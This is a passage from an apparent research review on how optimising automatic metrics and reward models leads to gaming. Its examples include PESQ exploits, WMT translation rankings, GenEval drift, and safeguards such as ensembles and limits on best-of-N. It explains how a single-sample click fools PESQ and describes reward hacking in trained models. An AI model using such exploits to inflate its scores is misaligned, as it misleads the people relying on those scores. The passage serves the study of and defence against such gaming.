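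The listening test was small, but its results agree with POLQA and DNSMOS. Held-out metrics of intelligibility would have been less useful, because the words were still clear and these metrics did not detect the unpleasant sounds. The speech recognition error rate was almost the same as for the noisy original, and ESTOI, an intelligibility metric, rose from 0.79 to 0.84.

To look for other flaws in PESQ, de Oliveira and colleagues trained a third version to maximise both PESQ and signal distortion. It learned to put a very loud click at the start of each recording. They then tried this without a network, by changing only the first sample of every noisy recording to 666. This raised the average PESQ score from 1.97 to 3.46, which would have ranked fourth on a public leaderboard in June 2024.

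The click exploits two steps in the calculation:

1. PESQ first adjusts the two recordings to the same volume, which it estimates by adding up the squares of the samples. In a four-second recording with 64,000 samples of typical size 0.1, the sum is 640. A single sample of 666 adds about 443,600, so the recording appears almost 700 times as powerful as it is. The algorithm turns everything down accordingly and severely underestimates the noise.
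2. PESQ then divides the recording into short, overlapping sections and fades each one in and out. The first sample of the recording is multiplied by zero, so the click itself doesn't count as a disturbance.

De Oliveira and colleagues fixed this flaw by estimating volume from the 85th percentile of the squared samples, which one extreme value hardly changes. On the ordinary test recordings, scores from the repaired version correlated with the original PESQ scores at 0.973, so a correlation study on such recordings would have had little chance of detecting the flaw. The repair did not remove the separate flaw that the PESQetarian exploited.

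Neither failure required a neural network. In another experiment, de Oliveira and colleagues directly adjusted the samples of six noisy recordings over 25,000 steps to raise their PESQ scores, keeping the beginning and end fixed to prevent the click. The average PESQ score rose from 1.91 to 3.76, while POLQA fell from 3.46 to 2.73. The researchers heard distortion and strong noise in the results. For some recordings, the real PESQ score eventually began to fall while the approximation kept improving, because the adjustments were now raising the approximate score through its small differences from real PESQ.

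These results are from 2024. The exact flaws a network finds depend on its settings and random starting values, so, as De Oliveira and colleagues note, another training run might not produce the same effects. They also cite concurrent work that found similar problems with DNSMOS, so the risk is not limited to PESQ.

### Why the results differed

The three projects that asked people differ in almost every respect:

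| | Ludi | Shields and colleagues | de Oliveira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 17 measures of self-play and rules | Hand-written formula for simulated fights | PESQ |
| Earlier link to ratings | Measures chosen by correlation over 79 games | None reported | Designed to predict listeners' ratings of telephone speech |
| Search | Evolution, a filter for flaws, then a choice among 19 games | Evolution for 98 to 315 generations | Training a network with 30 million parameters |
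| People | Some of the original volunteers | 24 players | 10 audio experts |
| Verdict | Agreed with the metric on the best game | Slightly easier to control, not clearly more balanced | Worse than the noisy original |

An established metric was no safer to optimise. PESQ was designed to predict human ratings and had been in use for more than 20 years, yet optimising for it caused the only clear harm. The formula for fighting games had no such support, but players rated the evolved games, as a group, no worse than random ones.

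The comparison between PESQ and squared error is the most informative because the network and the training recordings were the same. De Oliveira and colleagues describe metrics based on signal energy as limited predictors of perceived quality because they do not model hearing. Yet training on squared error produced better speech than training on PESQ. One likely reason is that squared error counts every deviation from the clean recording, so it penalises a network for adding a loud sound. Some recordings that were very different from the clean one received high PESQ scores. A good target needs to penalise any bad output the search can reach, even if it is mediocre at rating ordinary output.

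The kind of search probably matters too. A four-second recording gives an optimiser 64,000 numbers to adjust, and the training algorithm can calculate which changes will raise the score. Evolutionary search adjusted far fewer numbers in the fighting games and found improvements by trial and error. In Ludi, a filter had already removed most of the broken games, and the successful search for symmetrical Mario levels was restricted in a similar way. But the cases are too few, and differ in too many ways, to separate the effect of the search method from that of the metric.

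None of these projects asked people to rate output from successive stages of one search, so they cannot show whether quality rose before it fell as search pressure increased. The fighting game that people liked best came from the shortest evolutionary run, but three runs are too few to establish a trend. The projects also covered only games and speech, and the same amount of optimisation might affect translations or images differently.

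PESQ seems to have been less dangerous when it was optimised less heavily. De Oliveira and colleagues used it to choose which version of each network to keep, from at most 200 passes through the training data. They did this even for the network trained on squared error, and listeners still preferred that network's output to the noisy original. Choosing by PESQ therefore did not cause the harm that followed from training on it, though nobody tested whether choosing by another metric would have given better speech.

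## What competitions and benchmarks show over time

In the experiments described so far, an experimenter chose the metric, the search method and how long to run it. In public competitions, dozens of teams know roughly which metrics will rank their systems, and each team decides for itself whether to optimise for them and how hard. The results better reflect how people use metrics in practice, but they are harder to interpret because the teams differ in many other ways.

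### Translation systems that lead the automatic ranking

WMT, the annual translation competition, first ranks systems with metrics and then has people judge a selection of the systems. In 2024, the automatic ranking averaged two learned metrics, MetricX and a reference-free metric related to COMET. For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage and then scored it from 0 to 100.

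Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that Unbabel-Tower70B came first in the automatic ranking in all 11 language pairs. Human raters placed it in the leading group of machine systems in eight pairs, but gave it the highest score outright only in English–Czech. In English–Spanish they placed it fifth among the machine systems, 4.5 points behind the best. The organisers think the automatic and human results differed probably because the team had used COMET to choose among candidate translations by minimum Bayes risk decoding. Unbabel-Tower70B was still the most successful entry from any participating team.

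For 2025, the WMT organisers combined five metrics to rank translation systems in most language pairs. They included two large language models that followed GEMBA, a set of judging instructions, partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use metrics to choose their output. Some teams then used GEMBA as a reward in training. Before the human results were in, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that the automatic ranking might still favour systems that use metrics to choose their output.

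*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reported the final results. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, came first in the automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from GEMBA and from XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET. The automatic ranking used a smaller version of XCOMET and ran GEMBA on different language models, so the training and ranking metrics were closely related but not identical.

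People gave Shy-hunyuan-MT the highest score of any machine system only in English–Korean. These are some of its other results, all from pairs where it came first automatically:

| Language pair | Rank with people | Its human score | Best machine system's human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
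| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

The ranks include a human translation as a competitor, and a range means the differences were too small to separate the systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall in the human ratings. It was in the leading group in 14 of the 16 pairs, although it ranked first on the metrics in only one.

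The Arabic result differs from the other failures. The organisers observed that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect. They note that reference-free metrics would probably fail to detect this, because they usually aren't given the target language. Several other systems near the top of the automatic ranking also scored below 4 out of 100 in human evaluation.

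### A high correlation with the wrong winner

For English–Icelandic, the Spearman correlation between the automatic and human rankings is 0.95, calculated from the published scores of the 18 machine systems that people judged. Most researchers would accept a metric with a correlation that high. But the system that the metrics ranked first scored 14 points lower in the human evaluation than the system people rated best. The metrics placed it only three ranks too high, which barely lowers the coefficient when there are 18 systems.

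In Egyptian Arabic, the same combination of metrics has a coefficient of −0.27. With 18 systems, this is not distinguishable from zero, but it is far below 0.95. A developer who had checked the metrics only on Icelandic would not have seen this problem.

### Other differences between the teams

The gap between the two rankings may have causes other than optimisation. Shy-hunyuan-MT differs from Gemini 2.5 Pro in size, training data and design as well as in its use of metrics. It may simply perform well for a small model, and in ten language pairs it was the best of the entries limited to open models of at most 20 billion parameters.

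The closest thing to a controlled comparison in the 2025 data is between two versions of the language model Command A. The organisers collected translations from the ordinary model, and a team entered CommandA-WMT, which had further training and used minimum Bayes risk decoding. People judged both in eight language pairs. CommandA-WMT did better in the automatic ranking for all eight pairs and in the human evaluation for six. The table leaves out Korean, which used a different scale, and Maasai, where nearly all output was unusable. Lower automatic ranks are better, and 1 is the best possible.

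| Language pair | Automatic rank, ordinary | Automatic rank, WMT version | Human score, ordinary | Human score, WMT version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

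The automatic gains in Czech and Egyptian Arabic were similar, but the human score rose by 6 points in Czech and fell by 39 in Egyptian Arabic. The further training included synthetic data and learning from preferences, so the metric may not have caused the fall. Even so, someone who saw only the automatic ranks could not have told the two cases apart.

Two other entries, Algharb and Wenyiil, used metrics to choose among candidate translations without an obvious penalty in the human rankings. Human raters ranked both level with Gemini 2.5 Pro in English–Ukrainian and ranked Algharb first in English–Chinese, although three systems had at least slightly better automatic scores there. This fits the earlier finding that using a metric to choose among a generator's own outputs is less risky than using it to train the generator or evolve new outputs, but two systems are weak support.

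The automatic ranking also affected which systems people judged. For each language pair in 2025, the organisers took the eight best entries from the track for small open models, then filled about ten more places in order of automatic rank. A system that the metrics badly underrated might never have reached the annotators, so the competition is better at revealing overrated systems than underrated ones. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced that people would judge every system in 2026, although the task page (WMT, 2026) still allows the organisers to remove obviously bad ones.

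Annotator mistakes may explain some of the gap. A researcher re-annotated a sample of 40 English–Serbian documents. The official annotators had marked about 77% of the words in one system's output as errors, apparently because it used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, while the researcher marked about 15%. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro on this sample in both rounds, so at least that difference does not depend on the original annotators.

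### An image benchmark that underrates newer generators

GenEval is an automatic test of whether generated images match their prompts. Its 553 prompts specify objects, colours, numbers and positions. An object detector finds the objects in each image, the model behind CLIPScore checks their colours, and a formula compares their positions. When GenEval came out in 2023, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images.

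*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested it again on eight generators released over about three years. Each generator produced an image for every prompt, and six also did so for longer, more detailed versions of the prompts. Three people checked each image, giving 23,226 ratings in all, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for seven of the generators on the original prompts. The last column is a calculation explained below.

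| Generator | Passed by GenEval | Passed by people | Gap | Gap if GenEval were still 83% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.6 | 77.0 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 10.1 | 7.9 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 17.7 | 14.7 |

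The gap between GenEval scores and human judgements grew from about 3 points for the oldest generators to 17.7 for Gemini. GenEval ranked Gemini third, while people ranked it first. Papers that use GenEval often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the images. For example, the object detector was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. When Bagel generated a dining table, the detector identified it as a bench. This can happen without anyone optimising for GenEval. If developers had been exploiting the benchmark's flaws, scores would probably be too high, but the newer generators' scores are too low.

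Much of the gap could have arisen even if the images had not become harder to judge. Suppose GenEval is right about 83% of images from every generator, and is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad images. For a generator that gets half its images right, the wrongly passed and wrongly failed images cancel out. For one that gets 93% right, GenEval has few bad images to pass by mistake, so nearly all its errors lower the generator's score. If people pass a share h of the images, the gap is 0.17 × (2h − 1), which gives the last column of the table.

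This simple model reproduces most of the growth, so the gap alone does not show that GenEval became less accurate on individual images. But GenEval's accuracy must vary between generators, because the gap is much larger for Gemini than for Qwen-Image even though people passed almost the same share of each model's images.

Spearman's coefficient between GenEval's ranking and the human ranking is 0.90 over all eight generators with the original prompts, but only 0.09 over the six generators with detailed prompts. People passed between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the best four, so their true order is uncertain, but GenEval's scores for these four differed by almost 8 points. GenEval can still distinguish a 2022 generator from a 2025 one, but is of little use for choosing among the best.

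The errors also matter to a designer who uses GenEval to filter images from a good generator. Under the same assumptions, about 73% of the images it rejected from a generator as good as Gemini would match their prompts. In *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling image generators, GenEval failed 227 of the method's images, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them (84%) to be correct. GPT-5.5 is also an automatic judge, and it checked only the failed images, so the audit could not find any that GenEval had wrongly passed.

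### Metrics that stayed accurate for longer

Kamath and colleagues also looked for drift in VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt. They ran it with three question-answering models, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, and measured accuracy as the probability that a correct image scores higher than an incorrect one. Each model was accurate for generators older than itself and became less accurate for newer ones. Unlike the gap in GenEval's scores, this probability does not automatically change when a generator gets more images right, so a drop in it is better evidence of real drift.

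Their metric, Soft-TIFA, declined less. It asks a separate question about each object, attribute and relation in the prompt, then combines the model's confidence in the right answers so that one clear failure lowers the whole score. They suggest that unfamiliar images may affect answers to narrow questions less than answers to a question about the whole prompt, but warn that the same drift could appear over a longer period. GenEval also checks separate parts of the prompt, so narrow questions alone are not enough to prevent drift.

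In translation, two older metrics were still useful in 2024. *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports how well metrics agreed with people about which of two systems was better, on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. BLEURT-20 scored 0.82 and COMET-22 0.83, compared with 0.86 for the best newer metrics and 0.66 for BLEU. This may be because both compare each translation with a new human reference, which remains a guide to the right answer even when the style of systems' output changes. But these are system-level results for a single year, and as the Icelandic example shows, such a figure can stay high when the metric badly overrates one system.

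A translation metric's accuracy is hard to track over many years because the human ratings have changed too. WMT's ratings for 2020 came from crowd workers for one language pair and a mix of researchers and translators for another. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that these ratings correlated poorly with detailed error marking by professional translators. WMT has since changed its rating method, and in 2025 it also chose harder texts. If a metric agreed with people less in 2025 than in 2020, the metric might have become less accurate, or the people might have been judging differently.

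## Which safeguards have been tested

Developers can guard against overoptimisation by testing a metric before the search, combining it with other metrics, limiting the search, or collecting new ratings along the way. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards with stand-ins for human judges. The best evidence from human judges comes from translation, where choosing translations by several metrics together worked better than using one.

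### Forecasting the gain from a gentle search

A correlation coefficient does not say how much quality a search will gain. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a method called PACE that estimates the gain before the search, using artefacts that at least two people have rated. The forecast is

gain in human-rated quality ≈ A√d + Bd,

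where d is the KL divergence of the search.

The quantity A measures alignment between metric and quality, and equals √2 times their correlation times the standard deviation of quality. Suppose a metric correlates with enjoyment at 0.42, as the number of enemies did in the larger Mario study, and enjoyment has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Then A is about 0.89, and at d = 0.10 the predicted gain from the first term is 0.28 points.

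B measures curvature, or how the gain bends away from the first term as the search gets stronger. It is zero when metric and quality are jointly normal. When artefacts with extreme scores tend to be worse than average, B is usually negative and the gain starts to level off. With B at −0.5, the forecast in the example drops to 0.23 points. Artefacts with very low scores affect B as much as those with very high scores, so B can't be used to check what a strong search would return.

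PACE's formula has the same shape as the one Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N. They fitted theirs to the results of long searches, while PACE uses ratings collected before the search and claims only that its formula holds for gentle searches.

Choi and colleagues tested the forecasts on existing collections of rated summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and calculated the actual gain on the other 70% by giving higher-scoring items more weight in the average. They repeated this with 50 random splits. In most tests one person's ratings played the part of the metric, and other people's ratings of the same items defined quality. These are the results at d = 0.10, with a different rating scale in each collection:

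| Items | Source of metric scores | Actual gain | Average error of forecast | Average error using A alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | One person | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Summaries | GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Translations | One person | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 |
| Stories | One person | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 |

The average error was between 4% and 17% of the gain, which is accurate enough to be useful. But the tests stop at d = 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 is beyond that, at 0.19. Choi and colleagues tried eleven values of N from 2 to 64 in 191 cases, and only 4 of the 2,101 results fell within the tested range. All four were at N = 2, with metrics that gave most items the same top score. A designer who used best-of-2 for half of her levels and ordinary draws for the rest would be within the range, at about 0.04 nats, but would have little to gain.

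Extending the curve to stronger searches would be a mistake. In the earlier example of a metric that overrates 1% of artefacts, a gentle search to d = 0.10 raises average quality from −0.02 to about 0.21, but best-of-100 with the same metric lowers it to −0.52.

Training may also produce a smaller gain than the formula's idealised search. Choi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 968 pairs of answers ranked by one reward model, then scored the results with a second reward model, without human judges. The gain was about half of what the idealised search achieved at the same KL divergence (0.021 against 0.042). PACE's predictions of the gain were off by 0.017 on average, hardly better than the error of 0.021 from assuming no gain.

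Collecting a second rating for each of 300 items is a modest amount of extra work, and the designer can reuse the ratings for other metrics as long as the items and the question put to raters stay the same. However, B is hard to estimate. Between 25% and 53% of its confidence intervals included zero, depending on the collection, and extreme outliers in 1% of the metric's scores made the estimate useless for the stories. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on pairwise comparisons, the kind of data the designer in the opening example has.

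### Rating the highest-scoring artefacts

Gui and colleagues propose a check aimed at the top of the metric's range. They applied it to the public collection with 32 answers per prompt:

1. Split the data for a task into two halves.
2. In one half, check whether the four answers with the highest metric scores are correct less often than the average answer.
3. If they are, find the N at which best-of-N gives the most correct answers and use it as a cap. Otherwise keep N = 32.
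4. Measure the effect of the cap on the other half, then swap the halves and repeat.

Splitting the data ensures that a cap chosen because of a chance dip is not tested on that same dip. Gui and colleagues found that the caps raised correctness by an average of 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32 on the six combinations of reward model and programming task that had failed. Over all 65 combinations the gain was 0.9 points, because most needed no cap.

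There was an exact check for every answer. People can rate only a small share of a generator's levels, so the designer has to choose which ones to show.

Suppose 1% of levels have a serious fault that any player would notice. A random sample needs about 298 levels to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, since the chance for n levels is 1 − 0.99^n. If the faulty levels are also the 1% with the highest scores, playing a single level from the top 1% is enough. If only half of the top 1% are faulty and all other levels are fine, playing five levels from the top 1% still gives a 97% chance of finding the fault, while a random sample would need about 700 levels for the same chance.

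Rating the highest-scoring artefacts has no such advantage when a fault is unrelated to the metric, but search does not make that fault more common either. The audit also has to cover scores as high as those the search will reach. Best-of-1,000 search returns mostly artefacts from about the top 0.1%, so a designer needs about 10,000 levels to get ten of them. Generating and scoring the levels takes little compute, and people need to play only those ten.

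A few playtests can reveal broken levels, but detecting a slight loss of enjoyment takes hundreds of ratings, as the earlier power calculations showed.

### Combining several metrics

Averaging several metrics, known as an ensemble, cancels the errors that differ between them and keeps the errors they share. Suppose each metric's score is quality plus an error, both with a variance of 1. The table shows how well the average then correlates with quality:

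| Metrics averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.82 |

With shared errors, going from 5 metrics to 100 achieves very little.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports the most encouraging results. The researchers trained five reward models on the same comparisons and from the same pretrained language model, changing only the random seed. To imitate disagreement between people, they also ran the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. If four models give an answer 8 and the fifth gives it 2, the mean is 6.8 and the lowest score is 2. Taking the lowest score therefore protects against overrating as long as at least one model does not overrate the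 answer.

Optimising a single small reward model by best-of-N led to overoptimisation. The researchers saw none up to N = 12,500 (a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats) when they used an ensemble of reward models and either took the lowest score or penalised disagreement between members. Averaging the members' scores also worked with clean labels, but led to overoptimisation with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 75% better than the average for single models. Four or five members were enough in most cases.

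In that experiment, a larger reward model both supplied the labels and served as the judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead trained reward models on human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then made five reward models from each language model, again changing only the random seeds.

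All 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 candidates, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Models that shared pretraining agreed more, including on answers that models with different pretraining scored poorly. Ensembles of models with different pretraining were therefore more useful. A larger reward model scored their best-of-64 summaries above ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87% for ensembles that shared pretraining and 85% for single models.

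Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member made the same mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators against them and looked for changes in the output:

- Answers from a chatbot trained to be helpful took the form of lists about 50% of the time. In the human preference data the figure was about 8%, among both preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original also doubled.
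- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

The models in the ensemble rarely disagreed about these outputs, so a disagreement penalty would not have prevented them. Eisenstein and colleagues think that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction once outputs are far from the training data. The list example would have been especially hard to anticipate, because the training data showed no preference for lists.

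Some ensembles require less computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one reward model with three separate outputs and reported less overoptimisation than with an ordinary reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025), which reviews later variants, describes evidence that giving each member its own small set of added parameters works better than only giving it a separate output. Members that share nearly all their parameters probably share many errors too, so these designs may save computation but reduce the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

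Ensembles also need scores on a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between answers to the same prompt, so one model may score every answer to a prompt 5 points higher than another does. The lowest score could then always come from the same model. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this during training. A simpler solution is to use each metric's ranking of the candidates instead of its scores.

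### Human judgements of translations chosen by an ensemble

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested this use of rankings with human raters. They generated 128 translations of each passage with the language model Gemini 1.0 Pro, then selected one using either a single metric or the best average rank across an ensemble of metrics. They compared these selections with the model's ordinary output, which takes the most probable next piece of text at each step. Raters marked errors in translations of 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every version of a given passage.

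Choosing translations by a single metric did not generally improve on ordinary output, and in four cases people rated the chosen translations significantly worse. This is less reassuring than Jon and Bojar's earlier results, in which their held-out metric showed little harm from choosing among existing translations. Held-out metrics would have misled Kovacs and colleagues too, because people rated translations chosen with the metric MetricX-QE worse than ordinary output, even though those translations scored higher on six other neural metrics.

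The best ensemble combined neural metrics with older ones that count shared words and characters. The translations it selected were significantly better than ordinary output overall and had the best human ratings in five of the six language pairs. One example shows why combining metrics may have helped. A Chinese sentence said that a seller had not yet shipped an item and could do so in the afternoon. A fluent translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock ranked best on two metrics but scored poorly on two others, and the ensemble selected a translation without the error.

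This is the strongest evidence for combining metrics, because people judged the final output. But it comes from one generator and from a search that could only choose among 128 existing translations. Each passage had only one rater, so Kovacs and colleagues could not measure how consistent the ratings were. The search also took a lot of computation, because minimum Bayes risk decoding with 128 candidates requires about 16,000 comparisons per passage for each metric. The researchers reduced this number in some ensembles by first discarding the candidates that a faster metric ranked lowest.

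### Limiting the search

Limiting search pressure keeps the search among artefacts where the metric's errors may matter less, without making the metric more accurate. It also prevents some real improvement.

Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning, a penalty on KL divergence works much like stopping earlier. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final score. With an ensemble that used the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the score. Combining an ensemble with a small KL penalty therefore worked better than a strong KL penalty alone, at least as scored by the stand-in judge.

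For best-of-N, the designer can lower N or choose less strictly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer rule that picks each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). If three candidates have scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30 and λ is 10, the rule picks them 82%, 18% and 0.1% of the time. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N, and λ = 0 gives a random choice. The paper also proposes generating k + 1 candidates, with k drawn from a Poisson distribution, and keeping the best. This method closely approximates the ideal solution under a KL penalty without any training.

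Each of these rules has a setting that the designer must choose. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose it. The method uses a sample of artefacts with both metric scores and true quality scores to estimate how average quality changes with the setting and to look for the point where more search stops helping.

One test used a metric that was exact for 95% of answers and wrong for the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about N = 50, the softer rule with a well-chosen λ gave roughly 10% better quality than ordinary best-of-N. In a more realistic test, with small reward models and a larger one as the judge, well-chosen settings reached peak quality and avoided the decline after it. When a reward model was wrong throughout, the best setting was no search.

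The softer rule may have little advantage over a lower N. On the six failing combinations in Gui and colleagues' data, a soft rule based on ranks gained 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32, the same as their cap on N. Both methods require true quality scores for a sample of candidates.

Average quality can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues claim that it can do so at most once. Their claim would make the best setting easy to find, but in the example with the overrated 1%, quality peaks at N = 12, falls, and much later recovers. A designer should therefore check the whole curve over the tested range before trusting a single turning point.

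According to Khalaf and colleagues, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang et al., 2025) proved that best-of-N overoptimises when N is large. Huang and colleagues also proposed a more pessimistic selection rule whose results should not get worse as N grows. Gui and colleagues could not compare this rule with their cap because the public data did not include the probabilities that the generator assigned to its answers.

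### Rating optimised output and refitting the metric

A developer can also retrain the metric on examples of the artefacts that search finds, which none of the safeguards above does. This involves asking people to rate optimised output, adding the ratings to the training data and fitting the metric again. Kovacs and colleagues suggest this for translation but did not test it. They warn that it is slow and expensive, and that the new metric may work only for the generator and search that produced the rated output.

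There is little evidence on how many rounds are worthwhile. If Gao and colleagues' untested formula is right, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* leaves open whether ensembles would still help when people keep supplying new ratings.

Repairs to existing metrics suggest that fixing a metric once is often not enough. Amrhein and Sennrich's retrained translation metric let through fewer wrong numbers than before, but still more than simpler metrics did. Removing the click from PESQ left its other flaw in place. The search can still find errors that remain after a repair, so the repaired metric needs the same audit as the original.

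### A plan for the level designer

The designer in the opening example wants to evolve levels that score highly on her small network, which predicts players' preferences from a level's gaps. Nobody has tested the following plan as a whole. It counts a tie as half a win. Its sample sizes come from standard formulas, which assume independent comparisons, so she should recruit many players and ask each for only a few comparisons.

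Before the search:

1. Restrict the evolution to gap numbers, widths and spreads within the range that players have already rated, and discard any level that a computer player cannot finish.
2. Collect 200 comparisons between new, unsearched levels. If the network predicts 70% of the answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 64% to 76%. If the interval includes 50%, she should improve the network before going further.
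3. Generate 20,000 levels, score them all and playtest the 30 with the highest scores. If one in ten levels of this kind has a serious fault, 30 playtests will find at least one with 96% probability.
4. Compare each of the 200 levels in the top 1% with a randomly chosen ordinary level. This has about 80% power to detect a preference if players choose the high-scoring level 60% of the time. If the high-scoring levels win half or fewer of the comparisons, she should not start the evolution.

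During the search:

5. Run the evolution 200 times from different random starts, and save the best level from each run after 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 generations. With 100 levels per generation this takes 1.6 million evaluations, which is manageable for a network with three inputs. Taking one level from each run avoids rating many near copies from the same population.
6. At each of these stages, collect 200 comparisons between the new levels and those from the stage before. For the first stage, use ordinary levels as the comparison. If the new levels win half or fewer, stop and keep the earlier stage. If players would truly choose the new levels only 45% of the time, this rule would still let the search continue about 7% of the time.

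After the search:

7. Run the evolution again from new starts, up to the chosen stage, and collect 400 comparisons with ordinary levels from players who have not taken part before. The fresh test is necessary because she chose the stage partly on the basis of chance results. She can ship the levels if they win at least 55% of the comparisons, since the confidence interval then excludes 50%. The test has about 80% power if the true figure is 57%.
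8. If the levels fail, add the comparisons from steps 4 to 7 to the network's training data, refit it and return to step 2 with new levels.

One round takes up to 1,800 comparisons, or 90 hours of play at three minutes each. The stages in step 6 take up more than half of that time. With best-of-10, the designer would skip steps 5 and 6, audit the top 10% of levels in step 4 instead of the top 1%, and need only 800 comparisons. If the metric and quality were jointly normal, she would still get about 60% of the improvement she would get from best-of-100.
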